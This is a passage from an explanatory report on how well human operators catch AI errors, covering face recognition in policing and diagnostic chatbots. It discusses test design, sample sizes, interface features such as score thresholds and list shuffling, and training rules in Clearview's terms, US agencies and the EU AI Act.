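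The simulators were easier to help than people were. They gave order numbers and email addresses at once, whereas a person might say only that they needed help with a return. They were also more polite and wordier. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. When Zhou and colleagues instructed one simulator to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits improved, but it resembled real users less overall.

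Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated users gave success rates that were too low on some similar shopping tasks and too high on others. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of real American users on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time with people on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. Part of this pattern may be chance, because the researchers sorted 18 tasks by only five simulated runs each.

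The results also show why it matters whom a developer recruits. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 or over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second comes from only 22 participants. The simulation also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who tested only with young office workers, or only with simulators, could easily miss such a difference.

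*VeriSim* (2026) is an attempt to make simulated patients more realistic. One model plays a patient who communicates badly, and a checking step compares each reply with the patient's record to keep the facts consistent. This setup might reproduce the incomplete messages in the Oxford trial, but a developer would still have to check the simulation against real people.

Simulation remains useful for repeated, inexpensive comparisons during development. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. They warn that their findings from customer service may not apply to medicine, which is a reason to run the human check separately in each field.

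### Whether newer models would do better

The Oxford participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and all three models are now badly out of date. In its reply to the trial, OpenAI said that ChatGPT now asks follow-up questions about six times as often as an earlier version did, according to gutsandgrowth's *Health Advice From A.I. Chatbots Is Frequently Wrong, Study Shows* (2026), a blog post about a New York Times article.

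Follow-up questions probably help with incomplete input. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Four versions drew out more information through set questions or a longer conversation, while the fifth let the user lead. The four were about 28% more accurate on average than the fifth. An answer counted as accurate if the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the one the user reported getting from a health professional. The study didn't measure what users concluded from the chatbot's list, so it provides no evidence about the second, larger loss.

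A family doctor who worked on the Oxford trial answers the objection about old models in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*. She writes that studies of newer systems for patient triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) suggest the same problems remain. The evidence for that is indirect. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covers a product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 52% of the test's emergencies, the product recommended an evaluation within 24–48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency department. That is a serious fault, but the researchers wrote all the cases, and no members of the public used the tool. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), which had no human participants either, argues that the format of such tests also affects how often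 models seem to fail.

The closest thing to a repeat is a Chinese trial, described in Huazhong University of Science and Technology's trial registry entry *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. In the trial, 6,360 adults each read one of 48 short cases and answered once without help, then again after using either a DeepSeek model or a search engine. Comparing the two answers can show who abandoned a correct first guess and who corrected a wrong one. The entry lists the trial as completed but gives no results, and the DeepSeek models used, v3 and r1, are already old.

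It is therefore unknown how well ordinary people do with today's much stronger models. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on benchmarks but were unsure whether their users would benefit. A developer could find out more quickly than outside researchers can. The Oxford data took less than eight weeks to collect, but publication took another sixteen months. The 1,298 participants were paid £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. Detectives and doctors would cost far more per hour, but a company with the money to train a large model could afford them.

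### How makers of medical devices test users

Companies that make infusion pumps or insulin pens have tested their devices with users for years, and call this work human factors or usability engineering. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains what it expects in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). The guidance aims to make new devices safe and effective "for the intended users, uses and use environments". The final text is from August 2026 and follows a February 2016 version.

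Such guidance does not bind companies, but it has had some legal force behind it. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, an FDA webinar on the earlier version, Hoste, Feng and Wiyor traced its basis to federal rules under which a device's design requirements had to address its intended use. Outside the United States, companies often follow IEC 62366-1, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. According to *US HFRD Usability Testing* (2023) by Emergo by UL, a consultancy that runs such tests, the standard is widely accepted by regulators, including Britain's.

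Device makers run two kinds of test. In formative tests, a few people try early designs so that the company can find and fix problems. At the end, the company runs a validation test to check whether the intended users can work the finished product without making harmful mistakes. Emergo by UL notes that the guidance strongly encourages formative tests but doesn't require them, and that devices rarely pass validation without at least one round of formative testing.

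The consultancy Emergo by UL tells device makers to exclude from tests their own employees and "key opinion leaders" (prominent specialists whom companies consult), because neither group resembles ordinary users. This advice would suit AI companies too, and would rule out testing an AI diagnostic tool mainly on the professors who helped to design it.

A usability test of a pump mostly checks whether people can operate a device that works as designed. An AI tool can work as designed and still give a wrong answer, so its test also has to include wrong answers and measure how many the operators catch.

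Many AI tools fall outside this system. Police facial recognition is not a medical device. A general chatbot usually isn't one either if its maker does not offer it for diagnosis or treatment, even if millions of people use it that way. American law also excludes some decision-support software for clinicians. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and the clinician must be able to independently review the basis of its recommendations. That exclusion relies on clinicians to catch the software's errors, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether they do.

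### How many people a test needs

The answer depends on whether the developer wants to discover problems or to measure a rate. If a problem affects a fraction f of operators, the chance that at least one of n participants runs into it is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The earlier FDA guidance has an appendix on sample sizes, and device makers commonly test at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. If a problem affects one user in ten, the chance that at least one of 15 participants will encounter it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. The table gives the chance for other cases.

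| Participants | Problem affects 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 79% | 54% | 14% |
| 30 | 96% | 79% | 26% |
| 100 | over 99% | 99% | 63% |

A small test is good at finding common problems but bad at ruling out rare ones. If none of 15 participants has trouble, the developer can be 95% confident only that the problem affects fewer than about 18% of operators. The calculation also assumes that the test includes the situation that causes the problem. For example, if detectives test a face recognition tool using only security camera images, the test won't reveal trouble with pictures of fake IDs, however many detectives take part.

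Measuring a rate takes more data. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new warning raises the catch rate from 30% to 50%. It gives one group the warning and the other the old version. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and want an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting one that is. The number of wrong outputs that each group has to judge is then about

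n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7] / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

Detecting a small difference between two rates takes a large sample, because the required sample size has the square of the difference in its denominator. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, telling 50% from 40% takes about 384 wrong outputs per group.

The calculation assumes 90 independent judgments per group, so having a handful of people make all 90 is not enough. Some operators are more careful than others, so one person's results tend to be alike, and each further judgment from that person adds less information. To correct for this, the developer can multiply n, the number of independent judgments needed, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong outputs each person sees and ρ measures how alike one person's results are. With six wrong outputs each and a ρ of 0.2, the multiplier is 2, so the developer needs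 180 judgments per group, from 30 operators instead of 15. The test should also include many different wrong outputs, because using the same six for everyone would only show how people handle those six.

The margin of error also affects how a developer should apply a pass mark. If operators catch half of 90 independent wrong outputs, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. If the pass mark is 45%, the developer should want that whole range to be above it, not just the middle.

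### How such tests mislead

Too many seeded errors can make participants suspicious. If every third answer is wrong, people start to check everything, which raises the catch rate and lowers the acceptance rate. Several of the clinician trials had this weakness, including the one in Pakistan that planted errors in half of the cases. However, a realistic error rate requires more judgments. At a ρ of 0.2, a developer could have 30 operators per group judge 20 cases each, six of them wrong, which makes 600 judgments per group. If only 5% of the outputs are wrong, as with a good tool, each group would need 42 operators judging 60 cases each, or 2,520 judgments. One compromise is to seed errors more often than they really occur but still keep them uncommon, and to say so when reporting the result.

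Testing people right after training also makes the tool look safer than it will be in use. Participants who finished a course that morning remember its warnings, while an operator may not meet the first serious error until months later. Device makers often leave a gap between training and testing for this reason, but an hour or a day is still much shorter than the gap in real work. A developer that relies heavily on training should therefore test some participants again after a few months.

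A test without time pressure overstates what busy people will do. Testers should measure how long the task takes in a working clinic or police department and give participants the same amount of time. Participants should also have other tasks competing for their attention, as they would at work.

Volunteers know that someone is watching them. Most people probably take more care when watched, but those playing a role may take less, because nobody will be arrested or fall ill if they are wrong. The Oxford participants were neither in pain nor frightened, and Bean and colleagues recommend more realistic tests once a model succeeds with written scenarios. Being watched affects both groups, so it distorts comparisons between them less than it distorts each group's rates. A developer can therefore trust a finding that one version of the tool beats another more than a catch rate of 50%, which needs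 checking with seeded cases in live use.

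## Designing the tool so that less depends on skill

If operators miss half the tool's errors in a test, the developer can change the tool. The developer doesn't need to know the operators to decide which inputs the tool accepts, what appears on the screen and in what order. These choices also affect people who skipped the training. Most have a drawback, because a feature that makes people doubt the tool's wrong outputs tends to make them doubt its right ones too.

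Under the formula for combined accuracy, a feature that lowers the acceptance rate has to raise the catch rate by p/(1 − p) times as much to break even. For a tool that is right 90% of the time (p = 0.9), the factor is 9, so a 2-point drop in the acceptance rate requires an 18-point rise in the catch rate. If acting on a wrong output does ten times the harm of rejecting a right one, the factor falls to 0.9. A feature that makes operators more sceptical could therefore help in a police search but do harm on a sepsis alert.

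### Refusing poor pictures

A tool that refuses poor probe images prevents searches whose results nobody could check. Merino and colleagues found that people comparing very small faces were guessing but still felt sure. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy photo of a hooded, partly hidden face. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* suggests software that would measure the quality of a probe image, estimate the chance of a reliable match and warn the user. It lists this as a research need, so developers can't yet copy a proven design.

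The check on photo quality should come before the search. Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim, in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, asked fingerprint examiners whether marks were good enough to compare. Examiners were more likely to say yes when they saw the mark beside another person's print than when they saw it alone. Detectives may also accept a bad photo once they see a plausible candidate next to it.

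A strict limit would also lose real leads. The algorithm in Merino's experiment was still right about 95% of the time on faces too small for people to judge. Refusals may tempt people to substitute another picture. In one case the Federation of American Scientists describes, a surveillance picture was too poor to give results, so a detective searched with a photo of the actor Woody Harrelson, whom he thought the suspect resembled.

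A quality check would probably not have helped Angela Lipps either, because a photo on a fake ID can be sharp. In such cases, the software could have the operator enter where the picture came from and print that beside the result.

### Setting a minimum similarity score

With a minimum score, a search can return nobody, so the operator doesn't have to reject a list of lookalikes. The table extends the earlier example of 1,000 searches in a database of 10 million faces, with the culprit present half the time. It assumes, for illustration only, that the software finds 95%, 90% and 80% of the culprits who are in the database as the minimum score rises.

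| False match rate | Culprits listed | Innocent candidates | Share of candidates who are culprits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 475 | 10,000 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 450 | 1,000 | 31% |
| 1 in 100 million | 400 | 100 | 80% |

Moving from the first row to the last removes 9,900 innocent candidates but also loses 75 culprits. At the strictest setting, about nine in ten searches for someone who isn't in the database return an empty list. The mistakes that remain may be harder to catch, because a lone candidate who passed a strict limit looks more convincing than one in a list of ten.

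The number of missed matches depends on the pictures. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best algorithm in NIST's tests misses about one true match in 500 when it compares mugshots at a false match rate of one in a million. With pictures from a kiosk, it misses about one in 30. It would probably miss even more with pictures from a shop's security camera.

A single limit also doesn't protect everyone equally. At the same setting, the top algorithm of March 2025 wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35–50, but about one in 50 among West African women over 65. Estimates for such narrow groups are noisy, and according to the report, Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, says he sees a factor of only about 1.5 between racial groups in practice. Still, a developer that sets its limit using the average face will give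 some groups much less protection than it intended.

### Hiding scores and shuffling lists

The best evidence on how the order of candidates affects examiners comes from fingerprints, where software also returns a ranked list. In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) gave 23 professional examiners 3,680 lists of 15 prints each as part of their normal casework, and varied the position of the matching print. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. When they matched the wrong print, it was more likely to be one near the top, even if the right one was further down.

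*Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), which appears to describe the same experiment, also reports that position mattered most when examiners spent little time on a comparison, and that the scores of the matching prints had no effect.

This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test with volunteers, but it doesn't quite show that shuffling works. Examiners still favoured the top of the list when the researchers had chosen the order. Shuffling stops this habit from favouring the closest lookalike, but doesn't remove it. Telling examiners that the order is random might do that.

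The longer the list, the further down shuffling can push the culprit. Each algorithm returned 243 candidates in Robert Williams's case. If a list that long were shuffled, a culprit whom the software had ranked first would be 122nd on average. Shuffling is therefore practical only for short lists, and keeping lists short requires a minimum score. Shuffling also can't make up for an operator's poor face matching, since the passport staff in White's study did badly even with shuffled lists of only eight faces.

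There is less evidence for hiding scores from the person comparing the faces. Random scores changed how alike faces looked to Stewart and Kukucka's participants, but not whom they picked. The better reason to hide scores is that they mislead people who use the result later, such as the officer who wrote down "a 93% match" for Robert Dillon. Leaving the number off the exported result would have little downside. But hiding the software's answer completely could reduce accuracy, because Carragher and Hancock's participants became more accurate when they saw a good system's answer.

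Stewart and Kukucka, in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, also propose adding faces of people who can't be guilty, such as lookalikes who had died before the crime, to the list of possible matches. On an ordinary list, picking an innocent person looks like a correct match. Including known innocents makes some of those mistakes visible at once, though it gives the operator more faces to check.

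### Asking for the operator's own judgement first

Stewart and Kukucka also suggest hiding the software's scores until the operator has recorded a decision. Operators could then change their minds, but the record would show that they had. This is meant to reduce automation bias, or at least make it visible.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before taking an AI's suggestion, including one that asked for their own answer first. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which is a commercial problem for a developer whose customers can choose another product.

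Studies from 2025 and 2026 are less encouraging about having users answer before they see the AI's advice. Chanda's physicians and the people in Berger's datasets did this, yet they still accepted some wrong advice and rejected some correct advice. Neither result shows what they would have done if they had seen the advice immediately. Everett's 2026 trial varied the order, and AI helped either way.

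Answering before seeing the tool's output may still help people keep their skills, as it perhaps did for the clinicians who used AI Consult in Kenya. But the extra step takes time and suits some tools badly. A sepsis alert is most useful when nobody has thought of sepsis yet, so there may be no earlier judgement to record.

### Showing explanations and uncertainty

Developers often hope that an explanation will help people notice when the tool is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, including chest X-rays. Some of the AI advice came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw which parts of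 the X-ray had influenced the model.

Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, and that 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance. So the explanations did little, if anything, to protect clinicians from a model with a crude and systematic fault.

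Other kinds of explanation have had mixed results. In Mishra's experiment on car prices, people who saw explanations and separate verdicts accepted more good advice but caught fewer errors. The citations in Chanda's study suggest that evidence people can check is more useful than a picture of what influenced the model, but only if that evidence doesn't appear to support a wrong answer.

Showing uncertainty could help if the numbers are calibrated, meaning that outputs marked 70% likely are right about 70% of the time. Calibration is difficult for a face search, because the software can't estimate from a face how likely the database is to include the culprit. A medical model is more likely to be well calibrated if hospitals send back the final diagnoses.

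### Asking for missing facts and for corroboration

A chatbot that asks about symptoms could recover some of the information that users in the Oxford trial left out. This is probably the best-supported feature discussed here, because drawing out more information made the chatbot more accurate in the experiment with Fitbit users. The questions make the conversation longer, however, and some people will give up before the end.

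Police software could similarly require someone to enter the evidence supporting a match before the search can be closed. Nobody seems to have tested whether this prevents wrongful arrests. Officers usually look for corroboration after the search, so the software would have to send a reminder later.

The wording of the software's request for corroboration matters too. New York's police have a special unit that can reject unsuitable images and treats a match only as a lead. They still arrested Trevis Williams after the victim picked him from a photo line-up, although he was much taller and heavier than the man she had described. An officer could have entered that line-up in a blank box labelled "corroboration". The software should ask for evidence that doesn't depend on what the suspect looks like, such as a phone record or proof of travel. A hurried officer can still type something meaningless,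 and honest answers take time even when the match is right.

### The case for removing the operator

All these features leave the final decision to a person. But people using a good tool often do worse than the tool alone, so for some tasks it might be better to let the tool decide alone.

Recent evidence comes from a study published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system that was right on 83% of very hard simulated cases taken from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

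The test was more demanding than an exam. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the study's 2025 preprint, the physician or AI starts with a short case summary and has to ask for everything else. A second model, the "gatekeeper", reveals a finding only in answer to an explicit question. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes MAI-DxO as a simulated panel of experts that chooses questions and tests and updates its hypotheses as results come in.

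*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticised the preprint because its 21 physicians, who were right 20% of the time, had no access to textbooks or colleagues. The *Science* study partly answers this criticism, since physicians with reference materials were still far behind the AI.

Another objection, raised in a Ukrainian news article (Сизов, 2026, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*), is that specialists or teams normally handle such hard cases, and the study included neither. The article also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases by itself. On the emergency cases, the newer GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without Microsoft's system. The advantage over generalists therefore doesn't depend on that system, which strengthens the case for removal.

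Some of the evidence comes from real cases rather than simulations. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) covers an earlier *Science* study by researchers at Harvard and a Boston hospital. In one example, a patient with a blood clot in the lungs was getting worse, and the medical team suspected the medication wasn't working. The model correctly suggested inflammation of the heart, based on a history of lupus in the patient's records.

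### What the operator still supplies

A gatekeeper model has the whole case in writing and can answer every question from it. In a clinic, somebody has to press on the patient's abdomen, notice that the patient is confused, and record these findings correctly. Good questions from the software reduce this problem, but a patient or clinician still has to answer them, so human error can still enter the input even when a doctor no longer makes the final decision.

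Simulated cases also leave out what happens to patients afterward. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the Microsoft study did not establish patient outcomes. This matters because at Penda, AI Consult improved documented diagnoses and treatment plans but was not shown to help patients recover.

Microsoft plans to test its system, MAI-DxO, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will receive their usual care, and those who agree will also talk to the system, so that researchers can compare its recommendations with the doctors'. The trial will test the system with real patients' answers, but if doctors continue to make the decisions, it won't show what would happen if nobody checked the AI.

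Someone also has to answer for the act. Lawyers could ask Richard Jager why he arrested Jason Killinger, and his answers exposed a custom in Reno's police department that they could not have learned about from a similarity score. This is a good reason to make a person responsible, but it doesn't show that this person should recheck every output, since an officer who approves whatever the software returns takes the blame without making anyone safer.

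### Which tasks could do without an operator

The case for removing the operator is strongest when the software receives everything relevant in digital form and a mistake is easy to undo. Comparing two good passport photos meets both conditions if a rejected traveller can quickly ask for help. Reading standard medical images meets the first, and in the lung pathology trial, pathologists seem to have passed up the model's correct answers more often than the model made mistakes. But a missed cancer is hard to undo, so a sensible first step would be to let the software handle the clearest images and send the rest to a pathologist.

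For diagnosis more generally, the case for using AI alone depends on the stage of the visit. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) reports that leading models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possibilities that deserve consideration. Newer models may have improved. The case is better for a second opinion on a well-documented patient than for someone who has just come in and hasn't been examined. It is much stronger where no doctor is available, because the alternative may be no diagnosis at all.

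The case for relying on the operator is strongest for arrests, because the software compares only faces, and it was bank records that cleared Lipps. The software should compare faces, which it usually does better than people, and detectives should spend their time on evidence the software doesn't analyze.

### How these features get lost

Deployers can switch many of these features off, or never switch them on. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's face recognition software, the software matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people. Amazon objected that the testers had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, while its documentation recommended 99% for police. But a busy police department might well use the default too. Developers should make the safe setting the default, and could lock it for police customers. A developer that locks it may lose sales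 to a competitor that doesn't, and will find it harder to control software that runs on a customer's own machines.

Operators also find ways around locked features. They can substitute an actor's photo for a bad probe image, invent corroboration, or enter a careless first judgement just to see the AI's answer.

None of these features applies once someone emails a result to another person. Software can put the probe image, its source and a warning on the same page as the candidate. If West Fargo's police had forwarded such a page, Fargo's detectives could have seen that the search used only the fake ID. But people can instead type the name into a message, as the bank investigator did in Kimberlee Williams's case, and no software setting can prevent that.

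## Requiring training and safe practice by contract and by law

A developer can't stop an officer from typing a suspect's name into an email, but it can forbid this in the contract. Contracts and laws can also govern what software design doesn't control, such as who gets an account and what evidence a detective needs before asking for a warrant. These rules only work if somebody checks that people follow them, which is usually left to the deployer.

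### What a developer can demand

A company that sells face search to police could set seven conditions for access:

1. The customer accepts terms of use that treat a match as a lead and require evidence unrelated to the suspect's looks before an arrest.
2. Each account belongs to one named person who has taken a course.
3. That person passes a test before the account opens.
4. A supervisor approves each search.
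5. Results leave the department only together with the probe image, its source and the other candidates.
6. The company may audit searches at any time, including the case files behind them.
7. The company suspends users or whole departments that break the rules.

Only the test makes operators demonstrate skill. They can accept the terms, or provide a certificate or signed approval, without doing so. The test could be short. Passport staff in White's study had 18 seconds for each candidate list, so 40 lists would take 12 minutes. Suppose 20 of the lists don't contain the culprit, and an officer fails by picking somebody on more than six of those 20. An officer who wrongly picks someone half the time, slightly less often than the students in White's study, would have a 6% chance of passing this part. One who does so a fifth of the time would have a 91% chance. An officer who always answers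 that the culprit is absent would fail on the other 20 lists.

The company would have to limit retakes, since three attempts would raise the weak officer's chance of passing from 6% to 16%. The test also measures only face matching, so an officer could pass it and still ask for a warrant without looking for bank records.

### Clearview AI's terms

*Notice of Intent to Award a Sole/Single Source Procurement* (2026), a file from the City of North Port, Florida, on renewing its police department's Clearview AI subscription, includes the company's terms of 6 March 2026. The terms require all users to complete training before they get access, but don't mention a test. Clearview teaches users the technical use of the product, and the customer must provide any further training needed for lawful and ethical use. The customer appoints an administrator, who gives Clearview a list of authorised users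 and monitors their searches. A supervisor must authorise all use.

Clearview can audit a customer's account if it suspects misuse or receives a report of it, but it has no general right to inspect how detectives handle matches. After a complaint, it may take "any (or no) action" it thinks appropriate, including ending a user's access. A detective who believes a false match isn't misusing the account in any way Clearview would notice, so these audits are unlikely to uncover poor judgement.

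Clearview has long left supervision to its customers. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI to provide tools for responsible facial recognition use* reports that in 2020 Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, promised training and compliance features but said police leaders would be responsible for enforcing the rules. Tor Ekeland Law, writing to Congress on Clearview's behalf, argued that face matches are "easily checked for accuracy with the naked eye", a claim the experiments with passport staff contradict. It also argued that departments' own staff trained officers to check matches.

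The 2026 terms would also allow the kind of hand-over that led to Angela Lipps's arrest. Customers may distribute search results for official government use, and that clause doesn't require them to include the probe image. A separate clause forbids users to run searches for unlicensed colleagues in the same organisation unless the order form permits it. That clause probably protects Clearview's licence sales more than suspects, and it wouldn't have applied between West Fargo and Fargo because they are separate organisations.

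Rules can have bad side effects. An older version of Clearview AI's *Code of Conduct* barred search results from "any court filing". The ban might have discouraged officers from presenting a match as proof, but it also gave them a reason to leave the search out of a warrant application, where a judge could have questioned it. The 2026 terms require customers to verify results independently before relying on them in any legal process.

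Clearview accepts no liability for customers' violations, and it caps its total liability under the agreement at what the customer paid in the past twelve months. North Port's first year costs $11,400. A wrongful arrest would therefore cost the company little under this contract, so it has little financial reason to check how officers work.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules for high-stakes uses

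Companies that sell general AI models have many more kinds of customers than Clearview and know even less about the operators. Their rules rely on professional qualifications. Under Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025, businesses that use its models to advise consumers in fields such as medicine, law, insurance and finance must have a qualified professional review the output before it reaches the consumer, and must disclose that they used AI. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids tailored medical or legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement. It also forbids automating high-stakes decisions, including those in law enforcement, without human review.

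| Rule | What the customer has to provide | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI: training before access | Completion of a course | Not specified in the terms |
| Clearview AI: named users | A list | The customer's administrator |
| Clearview AI: supervisor authorises use | A promise | The customer |
| Clearview AI: independent verification of results | A promise | The customer |
| Anthropic: review by a qualified professional | A promise | The business using the model |
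| OpenAI: involvement of a licensed professional | A promise | The business using the model |

None of these rules requires operators to demonstrate skill with the tool. The exams for a doctor's licence test medicine, not the ability to catch a model's mistakes. In Chanda's study, dermatology physicians left about two thirds of CORA's wrong answers uncorrected.

Model developers can check requests for misuse, but a request for a diagnosis looks the same whether or not a doctor reads the answer before the patient does. The rules also don't stop people from asking a chatbot about their own symptoms without involving a professional, as the participants in the Oxford trial did.

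### Federal officers who searched without training

American federal agencies show how a training rule can fail inside the deployer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) examined seven law enforcement agencies, all of which had started using commercial or non-profit face search services without requiring any training in facial recognition. The six with usable records ran the roughly 60,000 searches mentioned earlier while they had no such requirement.

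The figure may include searches by staff who had taken optional courses. At the FBI, though, only 10 of the 196 people who had used one service had completed training. FBI officials had told colleagues responsible for ethics and privacy that certain staff had to take the course, but in practice the bureau only recommended it.

Homeland Security Investigations, part of the immigration agency ICE, had the strictest policy of the seven agencies and did require users to finish a course before running searches in Clearview. GAO checked its records for the first year and found that 15 of the 106 people who used Clearview had run searches before finishing the course.

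Three other agencies couldn't have enforced a rule, because their headquarters didn't know that staff were using Clearview through free trial accounts. A developer can easily prevent this by requiring the employer's approval for each account. Clearview agreed to do this only when it settled a privacy lawsuit, according to the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies*.

Instead of training everyone with an account, the US Marshals Service asked Clearview to suspend the accounts of staff who no longer needed them, which cut active accounts from 103 to three. All three users had completed Clearview's course, and they now run searches for the rest of the service. This makes training cheaper and easier to check, but the investigators who receive the results may still know little about them. Under the terms Clearview published in 2026, a customer's order form would also have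 to permit licensed users to search on behalf of unlicensed colleagues.

The courses ranged from about four hours to 24, but an agency could truthfully report that its staff had "completed training" after any of them. Homeland Security Investigations required three and a half hours on policy and safeguards and another hour on using Clearview. The Marshals' course, supplied by Clearview, took about four hours and included example searches. The FBI's took 24 hours and taught staff to compare features such as ears and to allow for ageing.

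Agencies have since acted on seven of GAO's ten recommendations, including all those about training. The FBI made training compulsory in December 2023. In June 2024, ICE set up a process to ensure only trained staff could get Clearview accounts. Customs and Border Protection stopped using its two services and created a course for staff who might use others. The other three recommendations, which concern privacy, remain open, two at the Justice Department and one at Homeland Security.

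GAO closed the training recommendations after the agencies produced a policy, a procedure or a course. It did not report in its follow-up notes whether agents now judge matches better. Agents also get some results from outside their agency. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) told GAO that its staff no longer searched directly but often worked with state and local police who might do so. In an earlier audit, GAO (2021) advised ATF to track which outside systems its employees used, and it lists that advice as only partially addressed.

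### The EU's AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on both developers, which it calls "providers", and deployers. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened and postponed some of these duties.

The main weakening is to Article 4, on AI literacy. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) explains that providers and deployers originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular person's level. The EU's stated reason was that strict duties did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms in particular.

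Even the original article wouldn't have ensured operator competence. *AI literacy*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the law's definition, which covers the knowledge to use AI in an informed way and awareness of its risks. A detective could have both and still be bad at comparing faces. Article 4 applies to an organisation's own staff and people who work on its behalf, so it doesn't require a developer to train its customers' operators.

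The Act has stronger rules for "high-risk" systems, which include police face search and much diagnostic software:

- **Article 13.** The provider supplies instructions for use, covering the system's accuracy, its known limitations and the measures for human oversight.
- **Article 14.** The provider designs the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Before a deployer acts on a match from remote biometric identification, such as police face search, two competent people have to confirm it separately. EU or national law can exempt police from this if it considers the check disproportionate.
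- **Article 26.** The deployer follows the instructions and assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone solely because of a match.
- **Article 72.** The provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs in use. This doesn't extend to sensitive operational data held by police.

Article 26 comes closest to requiring operator competence, but it sets no test and lets the deployer decide who is competent. The two-person check in Article 14 should catch some careless mistakes, but it will be less useful against a close lookalike, because both people are judging the same resemblance. The provider has to state how accurate the tool is, but none of these articles requires anyone to measure how many of its errors operators catch. The exemption for police data in Article 72 may keep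 developers from learning about the errors that matter most.

Most of these rules don't apply yet.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 4, in its weaker form | In force since 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26 for police face search and other listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

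The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 72, but the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems start on the later dates. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. A police force whose face search system is already on the market when the rules begin may have until August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly before then.

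The duties for medical software could still shrink. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people equally well, and it can then limit requirements such as those in Articles 13 and 14. It can't use this power to limit Article 26, so hospitals would still have to assign competent people.

### What the FDA requires

In the United States, rules on medical devices cover training more fully than rules on AI do. A device's labelling must give adequate directions for use. For prescription devices, manufacturers can write those directions for licensed practitioners. The FDA can also restrict a device to people with particular training, but only if it finds that the device can't be used safely and effectively otherwise.

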